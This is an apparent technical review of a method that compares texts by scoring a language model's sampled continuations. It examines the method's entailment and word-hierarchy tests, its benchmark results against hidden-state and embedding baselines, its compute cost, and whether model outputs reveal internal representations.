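The test is equivalent to choosing, as the entailing text, the one after which the pooled continuations have the higher average log score. In the example, the two distances, 0.175 and 0.075, add up to the original distance of 0.25. Their difference, 0.1, equals the difference between the average log scores of the four continuations, which are −1.375 after the puppy sentence and −1.475 after the dog sentence. Both relationships hold for any scores because Liu and colleagues calculate the two distances on the same pooled set of continuations.

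In this form, the test counts anything that makes the pooled continuations easier to predict as evidence of entailment, even if it has nothing to do with logic. A longer sentence may make them easier to predict just by giving the model more context. A useful control would add irrelevant detail to the entailed sentence and check whether the predicted direction of entailment flips.

### Broader and narrower words

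Liu and colleagues use a similar test to find out which of two words is broader, such as "animal" compared with "dog". A narrower term is called a *hyponym* and a broader one a *hypernym*. A word can appear anywhere in a text, so its representation has to include what comes before it as well as what comes after. For a word u between a beginning s and an ending t, the score is that of the whole string:

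M̄_u(s, t) = M(s u t)

An autoregressive model can't easily sample text that leads up to a given word. For each of the two words, Liu and colleagues therefore took up to 100 paragraphs containing it from a collection of Wikipedia articles. They put each word into all these contexts, scored the results and applied the minimum as before. If the minimum is closer to v's function, v is the narrower term.

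A broader word can usually replace a narrower one without making a sentence false. For example, "The dog is barking" can become "The animal is barking". In statements about a whole category, a narrower word can replace a broader one, so "Any dog is an animal" can become "Any German Shepherd is an animal". Liu and colleagues suggest that references to particular dogs are more common than statements about all dogs, so the first pattern should predominate.

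With the same simplification as in the entailment test, the word that makes the collected contexts more probable on average counts as the broader one. The score includes the probability of the word itself, which biases it towards common words. "Canine" is a broader term than "dog" in WordNet, the dictionary-like database that supplied the test pairs, but it is much rarer, so the test could easily reverse them. Leaving the inserted word's own probability out of the score would show how much of the result depends on word frequency.

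### Do consequences dominate continuations?

The two tests assume opposite patterns. A narrower word should fit fewer contexts than a broader one, but a more specific sentence should have more possible continuations than the sentence it entails. Liu and colleagues justify the second assumption with an argument about consequences.

If u entails v, then u also entails everything v entails, so v's consequences are a subset of u's. If continuations were always consequences, v's continuations would also be a subset of u's, as the test requires. Liu and colleagues accept that many continuations are not consequences, but argue that consequences are common enough to determine the overall direction.

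In counts from ordinary text, a sentence is rarely entailed by the sentences before it. Merrill, Wu and colleagues took runs of six sentences from six kinds of text and checked whether the first five entailed the sixth. After they kept only the cases that two classifiers agreed on and people removed the errors, the share of runs with an entailed sixth sentence ranged from 0.24% on Wikipedia to 1.88% in a collection of news articles. The true share may be higher, because the classifiers can miss cases. If a model's continuations resemble ordinary text, 40 of them would contain fewer than one strict consequence on average, even at the rate for news.

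The argument also relies on a loose idea of consequence. For example, it treats "Therefore, I can't sleep." as a consequence of "A dog is barking.", which makes it plausible but does not entail it. Counting plausible results makes consequences much more common, but it breaks the step from v to u. "A dog is barking too far away to hear." entails "A dog is barking.", but "Therefore, I can't sleep." is not a plausible result of it.

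Specific sentences also rule out continuations that general ones allow. "The dog's name is Spot." can follow "A dog is barking." but can't follow the sentence about Cody. Bradley and colleagues make the more general point that extending a text restricts the contexts in which it can appear. This effect favors containment in the opposite direction from the one the test assumes.

Another result from Merrill, Wu and colleagues gives the argument some support. Although consequences are rare, they tend to be more probable continuations than other sentences in the same datasets. This surprised the researchers because an earlier theory had assumed that writers avoid saying what they have already implied. But writers often do so to repeat a point, for example for emphasis (44% of the entailed sentences examined), or to summarize or conclude (36%). The earlier theory did predict the direction of the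 effect better for sentences that differed in "and" or "or".

The entailment test beats chance on labelled pairs, so pooled continuations contain some information about the direction of entailment. But the argument about consequences does not convincingly explain why.

### Can text alone provide meaning?

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a more basic objection in 2020. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate. A language model trains only on strings, so they claim that its training "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". If they are right, a distribution over a text's continuations can't represent the text's meaning either, because the continuations are also only strings.

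Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, reply that the form of a text contains traces of its authors' intentions. Their simplest proof imagines speakers who choose at random among all the sentences they believe to be true. In this case, x entails y if and only if

p(x y) = p(x x)

If x entails y, a speaker who has just said x is as likely to say y as to repeat x, because everyone who believes x also believes y. If x does not entail y, some speakers who believe x may repeat it but will never say y because they don't believe it, which makes p(x y) smaller than p(x x). A model that had learned these probabilities perfectly would therefore contain the entailment relations, even though it had seen only text.

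Real speakers don't choose true sentences at random, so the paper proves a second version for speakers who try to be informative and brief. It uses the ratio

p(x y) / p(x $) = p(y y) / p(y $)

where $ marks the end of a text. This is the theory whose prediction came out mostly reversed in real models. Language models' probabilities still distinguished entailment from other pairs better than chance, and better models generally did so more accurately. The evidence therefore supports the broader claim, that probabilities over text contain information about entailment, but not the formula.

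Both sides can be right, because they use "meaning" differently. The proofs concern relations between sentences, such as whether one follows from another. They don't show that a model connects "dog" with dogs, which is closer to what Bender and Koller had in mind. Liu, Soatto and colleagues say the objection fails under a suitable definition of meaning, but changing the definition leaves the original objection unanswered.

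Liu and colleagues call M_s a "syntactic meaning representation" and define it from the model's perspective. M_s describes how a text affects what the model goes on to write, whether or not that deserves to be called meaning, so that question matters little for a readout. The objection applies when someone takes a small trajectory distance as proof that the model understands two sentences the way a person does.

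### A special case of conceptual distance

Achille, Ver Steeg and colleagues (2024) arrive at nearly the same distance from a different question in *Interpretable Measures of Conceptual Similarity by Complexity-Constrained Descriptive Auto-Encoding*. They wanted to measure the similarity of images in copyright disputes, where two pictures can share an idea but no exact details. Their method describes each picture in more and more detail and checks when a description of one stops fitting the other. "Italian car brand" fits pictures of a Ferrari and a Fiat 500, but "A Ferrari" fits only the first.

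For an item x, the best descriptions h at a given level of detail follow the distribution

q(h) ∝ p_code(h) × p(x | h)^λ

Here p_code(h) is higher for simpler descriptions, and p(x | h) measures how well the description predicts the item. The number λ rises with the amount of detail allowed. At λ = 0, the item has no influence, so all items have the same descriptions and the distance between any two is zero.

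The conceptual distance is the average extra cost of describing each item with the other's descriptions. If the cost is ℓ(x | h) = −log p(x | h), then

d = ½ {E₂[ℓ(x₁ | h)] − E₁[ℓ(x₁ | h)] + E₁[ℓ(x₂ | h)] − E₂[ℓ(x₂ | h)]}

where E₁ and E₂ are averages over the best descriptions of x₁ and x₂. (The paper prints each difference in the opposite order, which would make the distance negative.)

To get from here to the trajectory distance, Achille and colleagues treat a sentence's continuations as its descriptions. The model supplies p(h | x), the probability of a continuation given the sentence, and Bayes' rule turns it around:

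p(x | h) = p(h | x) × p(x) / p(h)

They then assume that p(h), the continuation's average probability over all possible preceding texts, is about equal to p_code(h). At λ = 1, the two cancel in the formula for q, leaving p(h | x), so the best descriptions of a sentence are the continuations that the model would ordinarily write.

Putting this into the distance removes the remaining p(x) and p(h) terms and leaves half the symmetrised KL divergence:

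d = ½ {E₁[log p(h | x₁) − log p(h | x₂)] + E₂[log p(h | x₂) − log p(h | x₁)]}

The last step puts absolute values around the differences. This is exact when every continuation is more probable after the sentence that produced it, as in the dog and puppy example, and an approximation otherwise. The derivation also uses the probability of the whole continuation, while Liu and colleagues average over tokens. Averaging only rescales the distance if all continuations have the same length, but it can change which pairs are closer if the lengths vary.

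The trajectory distance is therefore roughly one point on a curve. Larger values of λ give more weight to continuations that are unusually probable after a particular sentence, such as "It was only ten weeks old" after the puppy sentence, and less weight to those that could follow almost anything. Achille and colleagues summarise the curve by the area under it, which agreed slightly better with human similarity ratings than the point at λ = 1 did.

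They also argue that no measure of this kind can be canonical. If the allowed descriptions included arbitrary computer programs, one program could search through all the others and find the best description of any item it had to reproduce. That program would be the best description of every item, and the distance between any two items would be zero. A useful measure therefore has to restrict the descriptions, and the choice of restriction affects which items count as similar. Continuations are a convenient restriction for language models because the model can both write and score them, but many of them describe the original sentence only indirectly. From "Then it fell asleep," a reader can infer that the original sentence was probably about an animal or a person, but not that anything was eaten.

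## How well does the continuation method work, and at what cost?

In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested their continuation method on GPT-2, Falcon-7B and the first LLaMA models, all now several generations old. They used it to score sentence similarity, infer the direction of entailment, order words from narrow to broad and compare images. The method did well above chance on all four tasks. It is less clear how much better it does than reading hidden states without a prompt, because the study never compared the two in the same model.

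### Agreement with human similarity ratings

The main test used seven STS datasets. The table gives average rank correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Readout | Model | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations | GPT-2 | 49.3 |
| Continuations | GPT-2-XL | 56.5 |
| Continuations | Falcon-7B | 65.7 |
| Continuations | LLaMA-13B | 65.3 |
| Continuations | LLaMA-33B | 66.6 |
| Probability of one sentence after the other | Falcon-7B | 47.5 |
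| Average next-token probabilities | Falcon-7B | 24.5 |
| Average of token vectors | ST5 encoder, 11B | 58.0 |
| Vector after contrastive training | SimCSE-BERT | 76.3 |

With Falcon-7B, the continuation method beat the best likelihood baseline by 18 points. That baseline, which scores how probable one sentence is after the other, doesn't improve reliably with model size. It reached 41.5 with GPT-2 and only 37.6 with LLaMA-33B.

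Liu and colleagues expect their method to improve further with larger models, but most of the improvement they measured was among the smaller ones. The average score rises by 16 points from GPT-2 to Falcon-7B, but by less than one point from Falcon-7B to LLaMA-33B, which has nearly five times as many parameters. Half of LLaMA-33B's lead over LLaMA-13B comes from a single dataset. Training on instructions and human feedback also made little difference. Two chat models built on LLaMA-13B scored 65.1 and 65.9, compared with 65.3 for the original.

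Trained embedding models have since moved much further ahead. *Learning Task-Agnostic Representations through Multi-Teacher Distillation* (2025) lists results for the 335-million-parameter model mxbai-embed-large-v1 that average 86.1 on the same seven datasets. An embedding model is therefore the better choice for anyone who only needs good similarity scores. Continuations are of interest because they come from a language model that has not been retrained for the task.

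### The missing comparison with prompt-free hidden states

The "last token" and "mean token" baselines in the study understate how well vectors perform, because they compare next-token probabilities. Comparing hidden states works better, even without a prompt. The average of LLaMA-2-7B's token vectors scores 47.1 in *ReverseEOL*, and *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* reports 47.1 to 49.1 on nine STS tasks for pretrained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Pretrained Qwen models scored lower, at 35.1 to 39.3. Continuations therefore probably outperform an ordinary vector by closer to 20 points than the 40 that the original baselines suggest.

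Even that estimate mixes different models and datasets. A fair test would compare one model's continuations with its own centred hidden states from a middle layer. Liu and colleagues used a validation set of human ratings to choose their distance function, sampling temperature, and number and length of continuations, so the hidden states should get the same amount of tuning. A researcher could use the same set to choose the layer. I expect the gap would shrink, though the published results don't show by how much.

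With LLaMA-13B, the study found that PromptEOL's prompted hidden states average 65.6 and the prompt-free continuations 65.3. But PromptEOL leads by 9.4 points on STS13 and 10.8 on STS14, while continuations lead by 7.2 on STS-B and 12.5 on SICK-R. Two readouts of the same model can therefore have nearly the same average and still rank many sentence pairs differently.

### Two successors

Achille and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the original one, used the same LLaMA-13B model and sampling settings for their conceptual distance. It averaged 67.3, two points higher than the original distance, and was better on six of the seven datasets and equal on the other. The extra calculation only reweights the sampled continuations, so it needs no further runs of the model.

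The other successor, *Conjuring Semantic Similarity* (Liu and Soatto, 2024), applies the idea to Stable Diffusion, a model that turns random noise into an image in steps, guided by a text. Liu and Soatto ran the model with each of two sentences, starting from the same noise, and compared its predictions at every step. The average on the same STS datasets was 65.4. It fell to 51.3 when they compared only the finished images.

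An image generator's similarity scores match human ratings about as well as LLaMA-13B's do. Much of that match may come from the separate text encoder that processes the sentence first. On a set of noun pairs, the encoder's similarity scores correlated with human ratings at 77.5, compared with 60.2 for the full image model. An STS average of 65 is weak evidence about how a model organises meaning, because very different systems can reach it.

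Neither successor tested the method on a newer language model. Liu and Soatto copied the language-model results from the 2023 paper, so those results don't count as a replication.

Recent work by Wang and colleagues supports one assumption of the continuation method, that different samples contain complementary information. They averaged the hidden states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model over generated text. The combined result from three independent generations for the same caption agreed better with the matching images than the result from any one of them. But they compared vectors instead of continuation scores, and their input included a prompt.

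### Entailment and word hierarchies

The entailment test used labelled sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset, and guessing the direction of entailment would be right half the time. The method's best accuracy was about 66%, which is 15.7 percentage points above chance and 9.3 points above the best likelihood baseline.

The test of broader and narrower words used 166 pairs from WordNet, and accuracy ranged from 62.7% to 68.1% depending on the model. The pairs are less varied than 166 unrelated pairs would be, because they come from 14 chains of words, such as puppy, dog, canine, carnivore, predator, animal, organism. Every two words in a chain form a pair, so this chain provides 21 pairs, and the five longest chains provide 112 of the 166.

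The results within a chain depend on one another. If the scores put "canine" in the wrong place, up to six pairs can be wrong. Even if all 166 pairs were independent, an accuracy of 65% would have a standard error of about 3.7 points, so the differences between models are too small to interpret. The advantage over chance is more convincing, but the study lacks a baseline that always picks the more common word as the broader one.

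Liu and colleagues also point out that the predicted hierarchies almost never contain loops, such as A above B, B above C and C above A. A mostly consistent order is to be expected, however, because the test favours whichever word makes the collected contexts more probable on average. If every comparison used the same contexts, each word would have a single score and loops would be impossible. The contexts actually change from pair to pair, so loops remain possible.

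### Images

LLaVA accepts images as well as text, so the same method can compare two images through the text the model writes about them. Liu and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 image pairs and 1,000 image-caption pairs that people had rated for similarity. They compared it with CLIP, a model trained contrastively to give matching images and captions similar vectors.

| Readout | Two images | Image and caption |
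|---|---|---|
| CLIP, best result | 72.1 | 64.6 |
| LLaVA continuations | 81.5 | 57.1 |
| LLaVA continuations with an added prompt | 81.5 | 67.6 |

Continuations clearly beat CLIP on pairs of images. They did worse on images and captions because LLaVA describes an image but continues a caption, often unpredictably. The added prompt identifies the text as a caption and asks for a description, so both inputs lead to the same kind of text. With this prompt, the paper claims a 13.3% advantage over CLIP on the average of the two tasks. On images and captions alone, the advantage is three points, or about 5%.

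Achille and colleagues later found a weakness in the original continuation method by testing it on LLaVA with the SugarCrepe benchmark. In this benchmark, a model sees an image and has to choose between the correct caption and one with a small change. The test used ten continuations of up to ten tokens from each input.

| Change in the wrong caption | Continuations | Probability of the caption given the image |
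|---|---|---|
| One object replaced | 90.4% | 78.8% |
| One object added | 75.7% | 36.2% |
| Two objects swapped | 69.9% | 77.6% |
| Two attributes swapped | 76.6% | 86.0% |

The simpler baseline does better when the captions contain the same words in a different order. This is probably because "a black dog and a white cat" and "a white dog and a black cat" lead to similar descriptions, especially when each description has only ten tokens. A caption's own probability depends directly on word order. On both swap tasks, continuations still do better than the contrastive models in the comparison.

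### How much the settings matter

More or longer continuations improved agreement with human ratings, but with diminishing returns. Liu and colleagues found that 10 to 20 continuations of 10 to 20 tokens each gave most of the benefit, and they used 20 continuations of 20 tokens in the main tests. A sampling temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, worked best. Lower temperatures make continuations too alike, and higher ones make them too random.

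The choice of distance function matters more for some tasks than for others. The table gives results for LLaMA-13B on six STS datasets and on entailment.

| Distance between the scores | STS average | Entailment accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference in logs | 64.0 | 63.6% |
| Hellinger distance | 62.6 | 65.8% |
| Symmetrised KL divergence | 62.5 | 65.9% |
| Squared difference in logs | 61.7 | 65.4% |
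| Total variation | 44.3 | 64.1% |

Four of the five functions agree closely on similarity, so the method doesn't depend on one particular function. Total variation does much worse, which is odd because it is closely related mathematically to the Hellinger distance. The function that Liu and colleagues chose for its similarity results did worst on entailment, though only by about two points.

### What one full stop changes

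Adding the missing full stops also had a large effect, raising Falcon-7B's average from 60.1 to 65.7 and LLaMA-13B's from 58.9 to 65.3. The effect varied a lot between datasets, as these results for Falcon-7B show.

| Dataset | As written | With full stops |
|---|---|---|
| STS12 | 44.0 | 56.3 |
| STS13 | 62.1 | 66.5 |
| STS14 | 44.7 | 53.0 |
| STS15 | 57.5 | 67.4 |
| STS16 | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| STS-B | 67.2 | 67.7 |
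| SICK-R | 69.3 | 73.5 |

Adding full stops could have produced the gains in two ways. It removes the mismatch in pairs where only one sentence had a full stop. In pairs where neither did, it changes the comparison from how each sentence might continue to what might come after it. Separate results for matched and mismatched pairs would show which effect matters more.

Even without this step, the method beats its likelihood baseline, by 60.1 to 47.5 for Falcon-7B. But the result weakens a main argument for avoiding prompts, which is that the readout can't then depend on how a question is worded. It can still depend heavily on the form of the text itself. Spelling, capital letters, tone and language should cause the same problem, since they all affect what a model writes next.

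The distance correctly records that the model continues the two versions differently, but a researcher would be wrong to read the whole distance as a difference in meaning. A small distance is good evidence that the model treats two texts alike, while a large one could come from differences in meaning, style or punctuation.

To help interpret a large distance, a researcher could measure the effect of form by comparing "The dog ate the bone." with the same sentence in lower case or without its full stop. If that distance were 0.3, a distance of 0.25 between the dog and puppy sentences would be little evidence that their meanings differ.

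### What a prompt adds

Liu and colleagues also tried adding short prompts to LLaMA-13B's input. Putting "The meaning of this sentence is:" before each text raised the STS average from 65.3 to 70.5. Putting "This sentence implies" after each text raised it to 77.8, higher than SimCSE-BERT's 76.3. They used the first prompts they thought of and didn't search for good ones.

One interpretation is that the prompt improves the measurement. After "The dog ate the bone.", a model might write about the weather or the dog's owner, and much of that text reveals little about the sentence. Adding "This sentence implies" makes the model more likely to state what the sentence says or suggests, so the same number of tokens contains more information about its meaning.

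The mathematics gives this reading some support. If s is the text, q the appended prompt and t what follows, then

p(t | s q) = p(q t | s) / p(q | s)

Both terms on the right are probabilities of continuations of the original text. For example, "This sentence implies that the dog was hungry" is a possible, though improbable, continuation of the dog sentence. An appended prompt therefore selects part of the model's existing distribution over continuations. A prompt placed before the text doesn't do this, because the model then processes the text in a new context.

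The other reading is that the prompt changes what the researcher measures. The model's own probabilities normally determine which continuations count, but the prompt puts all the weight on continuations that the model would hardly ever produce without it. As with PromptEOL's template, this brings the scores closer to those of raters who judge overall meaning.

I think the second reading better explains the higher score. If random variation were holding the prompt-free method back, sampling more continuations should have closed much of the gap, but the gains had mostly levelled off by 20 continuations. Achille and colleagues also give a direct example of how a prompt selects what counts as similar. They compared a photograph of Notre-Dame, a pointillist painting of Notre-Dame and a pointillist painting of a boat. The two pictures of Notre-Dame were closer with a prompt about content, and the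 two paintings were closer with a prompt about style.

Prompts also make the results depend on wording, which the method was meant to avoid. The two prompts differ by 7.3 points on average, and the benefit varies between datasets. "This sentence implies" added 22.1 points on STS14 but only 1.6 on SICK-R. The score of 77.8 shows that LLaMA-13B's continuations can provide good similarity ratings with a prompt, but not that its ordinary continuations group sentences by similarity in the same way.

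### The cost of comparing 1,000 texts

Comparing a single pair of texts takes a modest amount of compute, since the method needs only 40 short continuations, each scored after both texts. STS benchmarks compare each sentence only with its partner, so the compute grows in proportion to the number of pairs. A full table of similarities, as in RSA, takes far more compute because it compares every text with every other.

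With N texts, there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose a researcher samples 20 continuations of each text once and reuses them in all its comparisons. The model's scores for a continuation after its own text come from the sampling step, so each pair needs another 40 scores, 20 in each direction. The total is

N(N − 1)/2 × 40 = 20N(N − 1)

Comparing every pair of 1,000 texts means 499,500 pairs and 19,980,000 cross-scorings. At 20 tokens each, the model has to process about 400 million tokens, even if the computation for the original texts is cached. Hidden-state vectors need 1,000 forward passes. If the texts average 15 tokens, that is 15,000 tokens, less than one twenty-thousandth as many.

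The difference in computation grows with the size of the collection. For ten times as many texts, computing vectors takes ten times as many forward passes, while the continuation method takes about 100 times as many cross-scorings. It would need about 500 million cross-scorings for the 5,000 nouns that Schiekiera and colleagues studied. Running them in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

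Search has the same problem. Each new query has its own continuations, so the model has to compare it with every text in the database from scratch.

### Reusing a fixed set of continuations

Sharing one set of continuations across all texts avoids most of this computation. The model scores the set once after each text, and the log scores form a vector that a researcher can store and compare with the vector for any other text. This also makes search practical, because the model only has to score the shared set after each new query.

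*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) uses a similar shortcut to represent models instead of texts. It fixes a set of responses in advance and calculates each response's probability under each model, which gives one vector per model.

Liu and colleagues tested the shortcut on the STS-B validation set with Falcon-7B. They picked random sentences from the dataset and generated one continuation from each.

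| Continuations | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| 20 from each text in the pair | 74.7 |
| 20 fixed for all pairs | 49.4 |
| 40 fixed for all pairs | 53.3 |

The first and last rows both use 40 continuations per comparison, so the number of continuations doesn't explain the 21-point loss. Continuations from unrelated sentences are less informative. "Mortgages will cost more." can separate the dog sentence from the bank sentence, but it barely helps separate the dog sentence from the puppy sentence. "It was only ten weeks old." does help, but it will appear in the set only if the model generated it from the puppy sentence or a similar one.

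A larger fixed set might recover much of the loss. Comparing 1,000 texts using 1,000 shared continuations would take a million scorings, still only a twentieth of the number the full method needs. The low-rank structure that Golowich and colleagues found suggests that a limited number of well-chosen continuations could approximate the scores of many others. Liu and colleagues chose their continuations at random and left better selection to future work.

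The table compares the model's work for 1,000 texts under each approach, including the vectors that Wang and colleagues average over 128 generated tokens.

| Readout | Work for 1,000 texts |
|---|---|
| Hidden-state vectors | 1,000 forward passes |
| 20 fixed continuations | 20,000 scorings |
| Vectors averaged over generated text | 128,000 generated tokens |
| 1,000 fixed continuations | 1 million scorings |
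| 20 continuations of each text | 400,000 generated tokens and 20 million scorings |

The full method is practical on a small open model for a few hundred sentences. For thousands, a researcher could use vectors to find the pairs of interest and run the full method only on those. This would miss pairs that the vectors wrongly place far apart, so the researcher would also need to check a random sample of the remaining pairs.

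## Which readout shows what the model itself represents?

A researcher who selects pairs of texts by their vectors and then compares them by their continuations will find pairs on which the two readouts disagree. The compute each readout takes doesn't show which one to believe. Liu and colleagues give a reason to prefer continuations. They argue that because their method needs no fine-tuning, it "can faithfully reflect the original model's internal representation" of a text.

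1. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the resulting vectors describe a different model.
2. A prompt changes the input, so the answer describes a different text.
3. The continuation method changes neither the weights nor the input.
4. Its results therefore show how the original model represents the original text.

The first three steps hold, except that the method sometimes adds a full stop, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Counting the words that two sentences share also leaves the weights and the input unchanged, yet it reveals nothing about the model. The conclusion requires a further premise connecting continuations with what the model represents.

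### Useful is not the same as faithful

Liu and colleagues mostly rely on agreement with human judgements, which they take as evidence of "rich latent semantic representations" inside the model. The agreement shows that the model's predictions depend on meaning, because the continuation scores come only from the model. It also shows that the readout would be useful for tasks such as finding paraphrases. But the raters knew nothing about the model, so their ratings can't show that the model arranges sentences as the readout does.

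Faithfulness to the model and agreement with human judgments conflict wherever the model differs from people. When language models rate how similar two numbers are, their ratings depend on both the numbers' sizes and how they are written, and probes of one model's hidden states showed the same mixture. A readout that kept this mixture would be more faithful than one that removed it, but it would agree less with people who judge numbers by size. A researcher who tuned the readout on human ratings would therefore tend to choose the less faithful version.

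### Dispositions and internal states

Whether continuations are faithful depends on what "represents" means. If a model's representation of the dog sentence is how it tends to continue that sentence, then the function M_s, which scores every possible continuation, is the representation by definition. Faithfulness then depends only on how well 20 samples estimate M_s.

The definition covers only the function, not the distance between two functions, which Liu and colleagues say "can be picked arbitrarily". Different distances can rank the same pairs differently, so even on this definition, whether the dog sentence is closer to the puppy sentence than to the bank sentence depends partly on the chosen distance.

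The definition also fits any system that outputs next-token probabilities. A table listing a language model's probabilities for every possible text would give exactly the same continuation distances as the model, but it would have no hidden states. Continuation distances alone therefore can't show how a model works internally. If "represents" refers to internal states, faithfulness needs separate evidence.

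### The same predictions from different geometry

A small example shows how much outputs and hidden states can differ. Suppose the last hidden state is (1, 0) for the dog sentence and (0, 1) for the puppy sentence, so their cosine is 0. A linear map that sends (x, y) to (x + y, y) leaves the dog vector at (1, 0) but moves the puppy vector to (1, 1), which raises their cosine to 1/√2, or about 0.71.

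The predictions stay the same if we undo the map in the output matrix, which turns hidden states into token scores. Each output row (a, b) becomes (a, b − a), so a token with the row (2, 1) gets the new row (2, −1).

| | Dog vector | Puppy vector | Cosine | Token's score after dog | Token's score after puppy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| After | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 2 | 1 |

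The same holds for every other token, so no probability or continuation distance changes. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) checked this numerically with 100 random maps and 1,000 hidden states of 32 numbers each. The largest change in any probability was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

Real models have less freedom than this. Most normalise each hidden state before applying the output matrix, so inserting an arbitrary map before that step would change the predictions. The example still shows that outputs alone don't determine the angles. Any further constraint has to come from the model's design or training.

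One response is to replace the cosine with a measure that invertible linear maps can't change. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) explains why this fails for small sets of texts. When vectors have at least as many entries as there are texts, any such measure gives every representation the same result. With 1,000 sentences and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, it could not distinguish a trained model's hidden states from random vectors. It also ignores how much the hidden states vary in each direction, which may affect what the model computes.

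*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses a more promising quantity. It gives each word a direction v, whose product with a hidden state h approximates how strongly that state favours the word. If a map M changes h, the matching change to v cancels it:

(M⁻ᵀv)ᵀ(Mh) = vᵀh

Two words count as similar if these products rise and fall together over a large sample of text. A researcher could instead compare sentences by their lists of products, but at the last layer these products are the model's token scores, so the researcher would be comparing predictions, as in the continuation method.

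### When similar outputs imply similar states

If two models give the same next-token probabilities for every text, their last hidden states can differ only by an invertible linear map, provided that the hidden states and the output vectors both vary in every available direction. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reviews this theorem. Large vocabularies make the condition easy to meet. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens, far more than the number of entries in its hidden states.

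The same reasoning applies to two texts in one model. If h_u and h_v are their last hidden states and w_y is the output vector for token y, then

log p(y | u) − log p(y | v) = (h_u − h_v) · w_y + c

where c is the same for all tokens. If the left side is zero for every token, the two hidden states must be equal. But if it is zero only for the few tokens that the model is likely to write, the states can still differ a great deal in directions that affect only improbable tokens. The trajectory distance has this blind spot because it samples mostly probable continuations.

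Nearly identical outputs guarantee much less about two models' hidden states than identical outputs do. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models that arrange their clusters of inputs in different orders but favour the same label for each input. As the researchers lengthened the output vectors, both models assigned almost all their probability to the same labels, and the KL divergence between them fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. Yet the hidden states had almost no linear relationship throughout, scoring about 0.001 on a measure where 1 means that a linear map relates them perfectly.

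They also report a case that arose in ordinary training. Two image classifiers had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between cars and ships and the other placed them between cars and horses. Their linear similarity was 0.55. This is weaker evidence because the KL divergence between the two was about 1.1, so their predictions were not close. It shows only that models can perform equally well without having similar representations.

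A stricter comparison of outputs does give a guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, measure the distance between the raw scores, or logits, that two models give to all tokens, probable or not. They prove that a small enough logit distance forces the last hidden states to be nearly related by a linear map. KL divergence also limits the logit distance if no token's probability is below some value τ, but only through

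(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL

With 100,000 tokens, τ can be at most 0.00001, which makes the multiplier about 53 million. A KL divergence of 0.001 would then allow a squared logit distance of 53,000, so the guarantee is useless in practice.

Their experiments suggest that the gap is real. They trained "student" networks to copy a "teacher" by matching either its probabilities or its logits. On an artificial task, all the students were 99.9% accurate, but their linear similarity to the teacher was 0.58 when they matched probabilities and 0.999 when they matched logits. On images of birds, simple classifiers could recover features such as crest colour from the logit-matching students' vectors, but did barely better than chance with the probability-matching students' vectors. None of these networks were language models.

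### What constrains the earlier layers

These theorems cover only the last hidden state, but many researchers prefer to read middle layers. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends the theory to internal layers. Under certain conditions, two models with matching outputs have nearly the same internal vectors up to a rigid transformation, such as a rotation. This would greatly help hidden-state readouts, because a rigid transformation preserves the distances between texts.

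The main condition is that the later layers neither amplify nor shrink small differences too much. This is doubtful for language models. If later layers discard whatever information about a sentence isn't needed to predict the next token, they shrink the differences that a readout of the middle layers is meant to find.

Training may supply the missing constraint. *Not all solutions are created equal* shows that, in simple linear networks, resistance to noise in the weights supplies it, but accuracy on new data and resistance to noise in the inputs don't. The researchers also trained a nonlinear network to recognise handwritten digits. Ordinary training from small initial weights gave images of the same digit similar hidden activations. They then adjusted the network until its hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted labels for any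 of the training set. The geometry of a trained model can therefore be informative, but because of how training works, not because the task requires it.

### Hidden states as summaries for prediction

There is also theory about what hidden states should contain, whatever their geometry. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, start from the fact that a model predicts the next token from a vector. To predict perfectly, that vector must be a *predictive sufficient statistic*, a summary s that is as good for prediction as the whole text:

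p(next token | text) = p(next token | s(text))

To predict the next toss of a coin with an unknown bias, you only need the numbers of heads and tails so far, not their order. When a hidden process generates the text, you can predict what comes next from the probabilities of the states the process might be in.

Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in an earlier version of the paper, tested this on small three-layer networks. In one experiment, a process with four hidden states generated the sequences, and a linear probe recovered the summary needed for prediction with 90.8% accuracy. Accuracy was lower for two related quantities that prediction doesn't need, at 53.2% and 59.8%, but these depend on a token that the network had not yet read. With vectors from one token later, accuracy rose to 86.5% and 80.8%. The network's hidden states therefore contained the summary needed for prediction and also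 a good deal of information that prediction doesn't need.

The theory allows this because a sufficient summary need not be minimal. Even the complete text is sufficient. Sufficiency also doesn't determine the angles between vectors, since applying an invertible map to a sufficient summary produces another sufficient summary. The published version extends the work to large language models and finds that their vectors encode a document's mixture of topics. This supports claims about what hidden states contain, but not claims that cosine similarity measures that content.

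A summary that is enough to predict one token may also not be enough to predict a longer continuation. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random digit. After "01", the next digit must be the random one, so it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After "10", the process could be at either of two points in its cycle, and the next-digit probabilities are the same as after "01". But the digit after that is certain to be 0 if the sequence began with "01", and has a 75% chance of being 1 if it began with "10".

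Shai and colleagues trained a small network on a more complicated process of this kind. They fitted a linear map from its hidden states to *belief states*, the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to each state of the process. Distances between the mapped states correlated strongly with distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) and much more weakly with distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept information about later tokens that a continuation readout could detect but a one-token readout would miss.

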